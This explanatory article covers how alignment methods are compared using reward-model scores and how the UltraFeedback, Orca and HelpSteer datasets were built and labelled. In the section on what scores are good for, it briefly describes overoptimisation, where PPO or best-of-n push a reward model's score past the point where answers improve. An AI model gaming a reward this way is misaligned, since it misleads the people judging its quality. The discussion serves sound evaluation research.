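# Evaluating alignment methods with reward-model scores: mean reward, reward variance and win rates on UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Orca

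## How a reward model is used to score an alignment method

An alignment method is a procedure, used during training or when the model answers, that aims to make a language model's answers fit human preferences better. Asking people to read and compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so researchers often compare methods using a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a numerical score. They take prompts from a public dataset such as UltraFeedback, HelpSteer or Orca, generate answers with each method, and score them with the reward model. They then report the mean and variance of the scores, along with the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which one method's answer outscores another's. The reliability of these figures depends first of all on where the reward model's scores come from.

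### Policies, preference pairs and reward models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and produces an answer by sampling. The alignment literature therefore calls the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. The reference policy is the model before alignment, and researchers use it as the baseline for measuring how far a method has moved the model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, in which the reference policy has already learned from example answers and only preference training remains.

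That training uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. People can supply the marks, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists automatic sources, including the judgments of other language models. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to track how good the answer is. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the end of the answer into that number.

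The most common type is the Bradley-Terry reward model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula behind it in 1952 as a way of getting strengths out of paired comparisons, the kind of problem that arises in ranking sports teams. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

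Suppose A scores one point above B. Then e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives about 95%. Scores of 0 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 100 and 101, because the formula uses only the gap.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the dataset's labels become as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is

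loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

In the example with a gap of one, the loss is 0.31 if the dataset marks A as chosen and 1.31 if it marks B. The gradient is also larger in the second case, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change it most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives this loss in full and calls the underlying formula a useful approximation of human preferences.

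Bradley-Terry is a formula for tournaments, and it is not obvious that it should work for reward modelling. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where human votes ranked 130 language models over more than 1.7 million comparisons. An answer in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other answer, once, which is too little data to estimate a separate strength for each answer. The reward model instead predicts the score from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to answers that no one has compared. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn the preference probabilities this way, given enough data and a sufficiently smooth underlying reward. The standard reading of the formula also assumes that each answer has one true value and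 that annotators deviate from it by a random bias with a particular distribution, which are strong assumptions about matters of taste.

A regression reward model is trained on ratings instead of pairs. On the scale in *HelpSteer2* (2024), for instance, annotators give 4 to an answer that is extremely helpful, 3 to one that is mostly helpful with some room for improvement, and 0 to one that misses the point entirely. Training minimises the squared difference between the model's predicted rating and the actual rating. A score of 3 from such a model can therefore be read directly on the rating scale, whereas a score from a Bradley-Terry model can only be interpreted by comparing it with another answer's score.

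*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) presents what it describes as the first comparison of regression and Bradley-Terry reward models on matched data, with ratings and preferences for the same prompts and answers and the same 70-billion-parameter base model. The models were tested on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model should score the better of two answers higher. A regression model trained on helpfulness alone reached 93.0% overall accuracy, and a plain Bradley-Terry model reached 91.5%. Giving more weight to pairs with a strong preference in the Bradley-Terry loss raised its accuracy to 92.7%, and a combination of both approaches reached 94.1%. These differences are small and come from one benchmark. When comparing alignment methods, the type of reward model probably matters less for which answer scores higher than for how to interpret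 an average score.

### The methods under comparison

Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to reproduce a fixed set of good answers, token by token, with the same loss used in pretraining. It uses no rejected answers and no reward model. The resulting model often serves as the reference policy for the other methods, and therefore as the baseline in the results table.

Those other methods need a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy, usually the KL divergence. To estimate it, one samples answers from the new policy, takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the new policy than under the reference policy, and averages the results. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically and large if the new policy often gives answers that the reference policy would almost never have given.

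PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and each update makes answers that did better than expected more probable, with a cap on how much any one update can gain from changing those probabilities. The quantity it tries to raise is

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy

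where the coefficient λ sets the price of drifting.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training. It trains on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns an implicit reward, given by the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy.

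Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. It does not change the policy's weights, but it takes more compute at inference because the model generates n answers for each one the user sees.

### The evaluation, step by step

The evaluator first chooses prompts, preferably ones that were not used to train either the policies or the reward model, because a method's scores are inflated on prompts it was trained on. The type of prompt also matters, since a reward model can be reliable on small talk and poor on mathematics. Razin and colleagues warn that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's prompts and answers differ substantially from those the model is used to score. The number of prompts determines how precise the result is. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of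 about 2.2 percentage points, so a result of 52 to 48 does not show which method is better.

The sampling settings must be the same for every method, or differences in score may come from the settings rather than the methods. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so the spread among its answers to one prompt vanishes whatever the method. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range for collecting several different answers. A length cap can cut answers off partway, which hurts methods that produce long answers most.

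Each method then answers every prompt one or more times, and the reward model scores each answer. With several answers per prompt, the scores form a grid with one row per prompt. The grid below is an invented example that Lambert uses to explain how to select answers, with the last two columns added here.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Row mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
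| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.575 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.6 |

The mean reward is the average of all twenty scores, 0.51. Within-prompt variance is the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt, which averages 0.035 here. Between-prompt variance is the spread of the row means, which is only 0.004. If a paper doesn't define "reward variance", the term could refer to either of these or their sum. The unit of reward is also arbitrary. As Razin and colleagues point out, doubling every reward multiplies the variance by four, so variances from two reward models are not comparable until the scores are on a common scale.

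Calculating a win rate requires a second method. Here that method is best-of-4, which picks the highest-scoring answer in each row, and we compare it with the policy's first answer. Best-of-4 wins on prompts 2, 4 and 5. On prompts 1 and 3 the first answer already has the highest score, so the two methods tie. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), a paper on image generators, counts a win only when one score is strictly higher, which gives best-of-4 a win rate of 60%. Counting a tie as half a win raises it to 80%. In a real comparison the two methods would draw their answers separately and exact ties would be rarer, but a paper still has to state how it counts them.

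In the example, best-of-4 has a mean reward of 0.76, against 0.51 for the policy it samples from. This increase was almost certain, because the scores used to pick the answers are also the scores being averaged. The grid contains no evidence on whether a human reader would notice any improvement. The choice of reward model can therefore change the result more than any other choice, especially when some of the methods have already had access to that model.

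### Three uses of one dataset

A statement such as "we use UltraFeedback" is ambiguous because a preference dataset can serve three different purposes in the same paper.

Researchers can use a preference dataset such as UltraFeedback to train the policy. DPO learns directly from the pairs, so it uses the prompts, answers and labels. Researchers can also keep only the prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) builds new answer pairs for UltraFeedback's prompts and compares models trained on them with models trained on the original pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) also generates new answers to the training prompts and takes its feedback from an existing reward model, so a policy it trains "on UltraFeedback" learns from none of the dataset's original labels.

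A dataset such as UltraFeedback can be used to train a reward model or to check one. Both uses require the dataset's labels, because the reward model has to predict them. *VRM* (2026) uses UltraFeedback for its experiments and a cleaned version of it to measure how well reward models perform.

A dataset can also supply test prompts. In a typical case, the 2025 paper *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* takes 500 random prompts from the Unified-Feedback dataset, has PPO-trained policies answer them, and uses GPT-4o to decide which answer is better. GPT-4o is the LLM judge here, meaning a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. The comparison doesn't use the dataset's own labels. Scoring with a reward model doesn't use them either, so a high mean reward "on HelpSteer" need not show any agreement with the people who rated HelpSteer's answers.

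An evaluation that takes its prompts from a preference dataset can also depend on that dataset's labels. *Beyond Pairwise* also compares its policies' answers to UltraFeedback's test prompts with the answers the dataset labels as preferred, so the labels determine which answers the policy has to beat. Labels can also affect the scores unnoticed if the reward model was trained on the same dataset. It is good practice to report the sources of the prompts, the policy's training data and the reward model's training data separately.

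### What the scores might be good for

Researchers who rely on these numbers assume that reward scores are an adequate measure of an alignment method, and there is a decent argument for this. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) observes that reward models and evaluation metrics do essentially the same job, since both score the quality of generated text in place of a human judge. A reward model also costs little to run and applies one standard to every method. If it ranks answers roughly as people do, its ranking of methods should be roughly right too. Experiments can measure how closely its ranking of answers matches people's.

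A more cautious view is that reward-model scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. Bradley-Terry training on ordinary preference pairs uses only the differences between answers to one prompt, so the general level of scores can differ from prompt to prompt. This objection doesn't affect win rates, but it casts doubt on between-prompt variance and on means taken over different sets of prompts. Still, the restriction may come more from how people collect data than from the mathematics. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in limiting training comparisons to answers from the same prompt, and their theory also covers pairs of answers to different prompts.

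The strictest view is that a score used as a training target cannot also be the test. Gehrmann concludes that reward models and metrics, though similar, cannot replace each other, and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. PPO and best-of-n optimise a reward model's score directly, and may raise it past the point where the answers improve, a failure known as overoptimisation. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO may never have used that reward model, so ranking all four methods by its scores favours PPO and best-of-n. Lambert describes an experiment with a partial remedy, in which the researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model for optimisation and another for testing. But two models trained on halves of the same data may well share the same blind spots, and then the second would miss the errors that the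 first one rewards.

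## UltraFeedback and Orca: datasets whose preferences come from AI models

A reward model can pick up blind spots from its training data, so it matters how the better answers in that data were chosen. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback. The Orca dataset labels an answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo as the better one by default, without anyone comparing the answers in each pair.

### The making of UltraFeedback

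Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built *UltraFeedback* to collect preference data on a scale that would have been too expensive with human annotators. They began with 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. About 20,000 come from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users. Another 10,000 come from Evol-Instruct, whose instructions a language model had rewritten to make them harder, and 10,000 from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. The remaining 24,000 or so come from FLAN, a large collection of language-processing tasks; TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions; and FalseQA, whose questions have false premises.

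UltraFeedback's prompts lean towards requests for information. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used a language model to sort the prompts of several preference datasets into twelve categories, and 49% of UltraFeedback's prompts fell under information seeking. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2–6% of prompts across the datasets.

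The answers come from a pool of 17 models. Three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's Bard), ten were from Meta's LLaMA family, including Vicuna, WizardLM and Alpaca, and four came from elsewhere, such as Falcon-40B-Instruct. For each instruction, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random and collected one answer from each, giving 255,864 answers in total. They deliberately included several sizes of the same model, because a reward model could learn to reward a recognisable style if one model family always gave the best answers. Llama 2 is included at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so answers in a similar style vary in quality.

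Each model also received a randomly chosen principle in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Under one principle, the model had to be honest about uncertainty, and under another it had to end with its confidence as a percentage. The answers in UltraFeedback therefore differ somewhat from these models' default answers, and some of the differences between two answers come from the principles rather than the models.

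GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A model that has to give one overall grade may weigh accuracy heavily on one run and tone on the next, and Cui and colleagues used four techniques to steady the scores:

- Decomposition splits quality into the four aspects, so that GPT-4 answers a narrower question each time.
- A written standard defines every score. On instruction-following, 1 means an irrelevant answer, 3 means partial compliance, and 5 means that the answer meets all the requirements.
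- All four answers go into the same prompt, so GPT-4 grades them side by side and is less likely to apply different standards to each.
- GPT-4 has to write a rationale explaining each score.

Grading answers side by side probably makes comparisons within a prompt more consistent, but it may also make the scores relative. A 4 given alongside three weak answers may not indicate the same quality as a 4 given alongside three strong ones.

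One published example is a question about the best time to take vitamin D supplements. On instruction-following, GPT-4 gave 3 to a two-sentence answer from Falcon, 4 to its own two-paragraph answer, and 5 to the two longest answers, from Llama 2 70B and UltraLM-13B. In rationales that Cui and colleagues consider accurate, GPT-4 criticised the shorter answers for lack of detail. We would expect the same ranking from a judge that simply preferred longer answers, and a single example can't show whether GPT-4 was rewarding detail or length. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models can be biased towards an answer's length, position or style.

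In a separate step, GPT-4 acted as a tutor, reviewing one answer at a time. It wrote a critique with suggestions for improvement and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Each answer in UltraFeedback therefore has two measures of general quality, the average of its four aspect scores and the score given with its critique. Much of the confusion over the dataset's later versions comes from having these two measures.

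### How closely GPT-4's judgements match people's

Cui and colleagues drew 400 pairs of answers, 100 each from UltraFeedback and three other test sets, and asked three students to mark each pair as a win, a tie or a loss. Marking at random would match any judge on about a third of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with individual students on 59.7% of pairs on average, while any two students agreed with each other on 54.7% to 58.1%. GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of the three students on 68.6% of pairs.

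On this evidence, GPT-4 predicts a student's choice about as well as another student does. This doesn't show that 68.6% of UltraFeedback's labels are right, because three quarters of the pairs came from other test sets, and the students compared answers directly, whereas the dataset's labels come from separate scores for each answer. Whether this level of agreement is good enough is disputed, and HelpSteer's ratings come from people instead.

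A second comparison is less reassuring. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the students to compare their PPO-trained chat model with a rival model on the same 266 pairs. The table gives the PPO model's win rate according to each judge, in per cent.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1 | 59.6 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
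| Students (majority) | 78.5 | 68.1 | 46.3 | 64.3 |

The averages for GPT-4 and the students are only three points apart, but this is partly luck, because larger differences on two datasets mostly cancel. GPT-4 put the model's win rate 11 points lower than the students did on Evol-Instruct and almost 15 points higher on UltraChat, where the students did not give the model a majority of wins.

The judges also disagreed on coding, mathematics and logic, where GPT-4 recorded more losses and fewer ties than the students. An expert then worked out the correct answer to each question and counted a win only when one model was right and the other wrong. This gave 42.1% wins, 26.3% ties and 31.6% losses, close to the students' results, which suggests that the students were the better judges on questions with a right answer.

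### From four scored answers to one pair

DPO and Bradley-Terry training use pairs of answers. Four answers per prompt make six possible pairs, or about 384,000 across the whole dataset. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, and the missing pairs are presumably ties. Most later work uses far fewer because it relies on a version of the dataset with one pair per prompt.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) created that version in *Zephyr* and used it to train a chat model of 7 billion parameters with DPO. They marked the highest-scoring answer as chosen and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. They didn't always reject the worst answer because they wanted more variety and a harder training task. Researchers call this the binarised version. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), it has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000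 test pairs.

Because the rejected answer is picked at random, the gap in quality varies widely from pair to pair. On average, the rejected answer is the second best of the four in a third of pairs.

It is less clear which score determines the winner. Tunstall and colleagues write that they used the highest mean score. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that the same dataset used the highest overall score. Argilla, a data-annotation company that examined the records, also found that Zephyr's data used the critique scores. The difference can be large, as this constructed example shows.

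| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 10 |

A is the chosen answer under the mean. D is the chosen answer under the critique score, even though it is the worst on every aspect, so any of the other three that is randomly drawn as the rejected answer will be better. If D's 10 should have been a 1, B is the chosen answer under the corrected critique score.

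While sorting the binarised data by score, Argilla found errors like D's, where answers had the top critique score of 10 but highly negative written critiques. It found hundreds of cases, reported the bug to UltraFeedback's makers, and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. In the meantime, it built its own binarised version using the mean of the aspect scores, which changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts.

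The scoring error can't account for most of that change, because two thousand faulty examples could affect at most 3% of the prompts. The rest must come mainly from ordinary disagreement between the two measures, or from ties that the two versions broke differently. GPT-4's ratings seem not to have consistently identified the best of the four answers on a large share of the prompts.

To test its version, Argilla trained a model called Notus from the same starting point as Zephyr, changing only the preference data. Notus won 91.42% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and Zephyr won 90.60%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. The AlpacaEval gap is smaller than the standard error of about one point that Tunstall and colleagues give for Zephyr's win rate, though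 Argilla presents the result as Notus surpassing Zephyr. Replacing half of the chosen answers made hardly any measurable difference, perhaps because the top two answers were often about equally good.

Argilla left open which measure would work better once the faulty scores were fixed. Cui and colleagues trained reward models on both and found those using aspect scores slightly more accurate, a small piece of evidence in their favour.

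Other papers alter the data further. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* drops examples longer than 2,048 tokens. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* keeps the binarised pairs but replaces GPT-4's labels with those of PairRM, a model that compares two answers directly, so that the same annotator labels all of its training data. Two papers that report training on UltraFeedback may therefore have used different answers, labels or both, and a difference between their results may not come from the alignment methods.

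### What the binarised labels contain

Djuhera and colleagues checked the binarised labels by scoring both answers in each pair with a separate reward model built on Llama 3 8B. It gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that some preference decisions were arbitrary or concerned nearly identical answers. The reward model makes mistakes too, so its disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

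*Helpful or Safe?* found similar figures with two other general-purpose reward models, which agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of 500 random pairs. One of the two had not been trained on UltraFeedback. A scorer trained to judge safety agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below chance. The paper concludes that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality.

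That may be right, but 45.2% is close to the 50% expected by chance, and only a much lower figure would show that GPT-4 regularly preferred the less safe answer. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety, so most prompts give a safety scorer little to measure, and its preferences on them could be close to noise. The result does show that the labels carry almost no usable information about safety, so there is little reason to expect a reward model trained on them alone to detect an unsafe answer.

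*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on these labels as distillation from more capable models, since language models wrote the answers and GPT-4 graded them. On this view, a high score from a reward model trained on UltraFeedback means that an answer resembles those GPT-4 rated highly in 2023. People may well like the answer too, but showing that requires separate evidence.

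### The TruthfulQA overlap

Cui and colleagues disclose that UltraFeedback's prompts include every question from TruthfulQA, a common benchmark. They also searched for runs of 13 words or word fragments shared with three test sets, AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and removed 48 examples. They did not check other benchmarks thoroughly, and they advised researchers to remove any overlap with their own test sets before using the data.

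Tunstall and colleagues evaluated Zephyr on TruthfulQA, where it scored 57.44%, and Argilla also tested Notus on it. After researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed out that UltraFeedback included questions from TruthfulQA, Argilla warned that the results were probably inaccurate for both models. Both had seen questions from the test during DPO, along with a preferred answer to each, so a higher score could mean that a model had become more truthful in general or only that it had learned to answer these questions.

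The same doubt applies to later comparisons. Djuhera and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 46.84 to 50.26. Training on TuluDPO, a larger collection that shares many examples with UltraFeedback, raised it to 56.78. Unless the overlapping questions had been removed first, these gains are weak evidence of greater truthfulness. YodelJudo, in the Hugging Face forum question *TruthfulQA contamination*, names two cleaned versions of the binarised data, one from the Allen Institute and one from Argilla.

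Training a policy on the full dataset likewise inflates its reward-model scores on UltraFeedback's own prompts. The binarised version's 2,000 test prompts avoid this only if the policy and the reward model were both trained on the training portion alone.

### Intel's Orca pairs

Orca was originally the name of a 2023 paper on training models with GPT-4's explanations. Cui and colleagues borrowed its method of sampling FLAN tasks. In work on preference training, the name usually refers to Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset. Each of its 12,859 records contains a system prompt, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but no scores or explanations.

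According to Argilla's tutorial *Clean an existing preference dataset*, the Orca pairs were labelled on the assumption that the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo is always the best response. The labels therefore show which model wrote each answer, and they match a judgement of quality only when the favoured model wrote the better one.

A newer edition of Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* includes one record in full. Its question first defines the task, which is to convert a sentence into triplets of subject, predicate and object and list every triplet the sentence supports. It then gives the input, a sentence about AFC Ajax's amateur football side, which shares its ground, Sportpark De Toekomst, with the club's youth academy.

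Both answers give the same two triplets. One connects the amateur side to its ground and the other connects the youth academy to the place where it plays. They differ in presentation:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Starts directly with the list | "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" |
| First predicate | "has ground" | "hasGround" |
| Format | One bracketed list, with every item in quotation marks | Two separate lines, without quotation marks |
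| After the triplets | Nothing | An explanation of the subjects and predicates, and a note that other triplets may be possible |

There are decent reasons to prefer the chosen answer. The task asked for a list, and a program could read the chosen answer without any editing. The rejected answer's closing note also fits poorly with an instruction to include every triplet. But a person who doesn't know what a triplet is might find the explanation useful, and neither answer contains factual errors. The label doesn't record whether the difference is large, small or a matter of taste.

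A reward model trained on many pairs of this kind could score well on held-out pairs without learning much about quality. If the rejected answers often open with a cheerful offer of help, the model could score well just by penalising that phrase. The rejected answer to the Ajax question also begins with a stray space, which would be an even easier clue if other records share it. UltraFeedback's mixture of model sizes was meant to weaken such shortcuts. The Orca pairs lack this safeguard because the preferred answer always comes from the same source.

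Argilla relabelled the pairs to replace the assumption with an actual comparison. It first shuffled the two answers in each record so that a judge's bias towards whichever answer comes first would not systematically confirm or contradict the original labels. GPT-4-turbo then rated both answers and explained its ratings. If the originally rejected answer scored higher, Argilla swapped the labels, and if the ratings were equal, it marked the pair as a tie.

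GPT-4-turbo reversed the preference in about 2,000 pairs and rated about 4,000 as ties. It agreed that the chosen answer was better in the other 6,900 or so, little more than half of the total. Excluding ties, it reversed almost a quarter of the labels. Argilla then kept only the pairs with a clear winner, a winning score of at least 8, and no close match to a question in the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. This left 5,922 pairs, and Argilla reports that a model trained on them performed better than the same model trained on all 12,859.

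The relabelled data is an improvement, but its judge, GPT-4-turbo, belongs to the same family as the models that the original labels favoured. If it rates answers in its own style more highly, it will confirm some labels that a different judge would have reversed. The newer edition of the tutorial avoids this conflict by using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. It demonstrates the method on only a few records, so it doesn't show how many labels would change.

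### What a score on these prompts tests

When researchers use UltraFeedback only as a source of prompts, a high mean reward shows that the reward model gives high scores to a method's answers to single-turn prompts, about half of which are requests for information. Because every prompt is a single turn, the score doesn't measure whether a model can keep track of a long conversation. It is also weak evidence about safety.

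A score on the Orca prompts depends more on how the evaluator sets up the test. The records have a separate field for the system prompt, and a method may produce quite different answers depending on whether the evaluator includes it. In tasks like the Ajax one, the result also depends on how the reward model scores a bare list. If it gives higher scores to friendly explanations, the method that follows the format most exactly may get a lower mean reward. Reading a few dozen of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers is worthwhile before drawing any conclusion from an average over such prompts.

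The age of a dataset's answers matters only when an evaluation uses them. UltraFeedback's answers come from 2023 models, including a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia, and current models are several generations ahead of even the best of them. If an evaluation measures how often a method beats the dataset's chosen answers, nearly every modern method will have a win rate near 100%.

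AlpacaEval already had this problem by late 2023, because it compared every model with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In the results that Argilla collected, GPT-4-turbo won 97.70% of the time and the far smaller Zephyr won 90.60%. On MT-Bench, which has no fixed opponent, they scored 9.32 and 7.34 out of 10.

Old answers are also a problem for reward models trained on UltraFeedback's labels. The training pairs mostly have clear differences, such as an answer from GPT-4 beside one from Alpaca. A current model may give correct and well-organised answers both before and after alignment, with differences only in emphasis, and the dataset provides no evidence that the reward model can rank those answers.

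One remedy is to keep the prompts and replace the answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* takes answers from 30 open-weight models in 12 families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and compares pairs it estimates are likely to differ widely in quality. It reports matching or outperforming fixed selection rules with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. A language model still labels the answers, so using newer ones doesn't show whether people would agree with the labels.

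## HelpSteer: answers rated by people

It is hard to know how often people would agree with the preference labels in UltraFeedback or the Orca pairs. NVIDIA paid people to judge the answers in its published HelpSteer series of datasets. The datasets differ in their prompts, their answers and what the annotators had to decide.

### Five ratings for each answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) objected in *HelpSteer* that most preference data records which answer someone preferred but not why. A reward model trained on such data may learn to give long answers higher scores when the annotators actually preferred them for the extra information. *HelpSteer* therefore includes separate ratings of several qualities that might make an answer helpful.

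The HelpSteer team collected 10,459 single-turn prompts. Scale AI, a data-annotation company, wrote about half of them, and templates generated the rest. Many are business-style tasks with a reference text, such as summarising a document or extracting facts from it. The team's earlier models had done poorly on these tasks after training on Open Assistant, a dataset built by volunteers, who may have found such long prompts unappealing. HelpSteer prompts average about 2,500 characters and answers about 500.

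One NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters generated four answers to each prompt. Random sampling made the answers differ, but they all reflect one model's abilities and tendencies. About 200 annotators in the United States passed an English test and a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings, then rated the answers. Quality checks reduced the roughly 41,800 answers to 37,120, so some prompts have fewer than four answers.

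The annotators rated each answer independently instead of comparing it with the others. Wang and colleagues preferred this because the work grows more slowly with the number of answers. Ten answers need ten ratings, but comparing every pair would take 45 judgements. The annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The last column below gives each attribute's Pearson correlation with helpfulness, which is 1 if the two ratings rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

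| Attribute | A rating of 0 | A rating of 4 | Mean | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fully meets the spirit of the request | 2.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | 2.84 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout | 3.30 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | Language a child could follow | Language of an expert in the field | 1.44 | 0.24 |
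| Verbosity | As short as possible | Lengthy for what the prompt asked | 1.53 | 0.26 |

An example from the annotators' guidelines shows how widely one answer's scores can differ between attributes. The prompt is a paragraph about blue light from screens, with an instruction to summarise it in two sentences. One answer only repeats the paragraph's first sentence. It gets 4 for coherence because the sentence is clear, but 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. Two proper summaries both get 4 on all three attributes and differ only in complexity.

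Complexity and verbosity don't measure how good an answer is, so a plain average of the five ratings would mean little. *HelpSteer2*, the 2024 sequel, searched for the weighting of the ratings that did best on RewardBench. For its 70-billion-parameter reward model, the weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. When it used the same model to choose training answers, it kept only the first three terms. A mean reward from such a model therefore depends on the weights, and a paper that omits them has not fully specified its score.

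### HelpSteer2 and the measurement of agreement

Only one person rated each answer in the 2023 dataset, so the data can't show whether a second person would have given the same rating. *HelpSteer2* required at least three annotators per answer and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Each answer had 3.41 annotators on average, drawn from a pool of about 1,000.

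HelpSteer2 also changed the prompts and answers. It has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations that also supplied part of UltraFeedback. The average prompt is much shorter than before, at about 700 characters, and 29% of the samples are conversations with several turns. The two answers to a prompt always come from different sources. NVIDIA's own models, with between 8 and 340 billion parameters, wrote 86% of the answers, the open-weight model Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote the other 6%. Annotators rated both answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much higher rating.

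The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares how far apart two annotators' ratings are with how far apart they would be by chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two ratings of each answer) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure is calculated by pairing every rating by the first annotator with every rating by the second, regardless of which answer they rated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because differences are squared, a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

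Suppose two annotators rate ten answers, and each uses every rating from 0 to 4 exactly twice. The average squared difference expected by chance is then 4. If they agree exactly on six answers and differ by one point on the other four, the observed average is 0.4, so kappa is 1 − 0.4/4, or 0.90. Now suppose they agree exactly on eight answers, but on each of the other two, one annotator gives 0 and the other gives 4. The observed average is 3.2 and kappa falls to 0.20, even though the annotators gave identical ratings more often. Squaring the differences suits a rating scale, where confusing a 3 with a 4 matters much less than confusing a 0 with a 4.

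Agreement in HelpSteer2 rose over three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings collected | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The final filter removed about 10% of the samples by dropping prompts for which the annotators' helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points on either answer. It accounts for 0.085 of the total 0.326 rise in helpfulness, or roughly a quarter.

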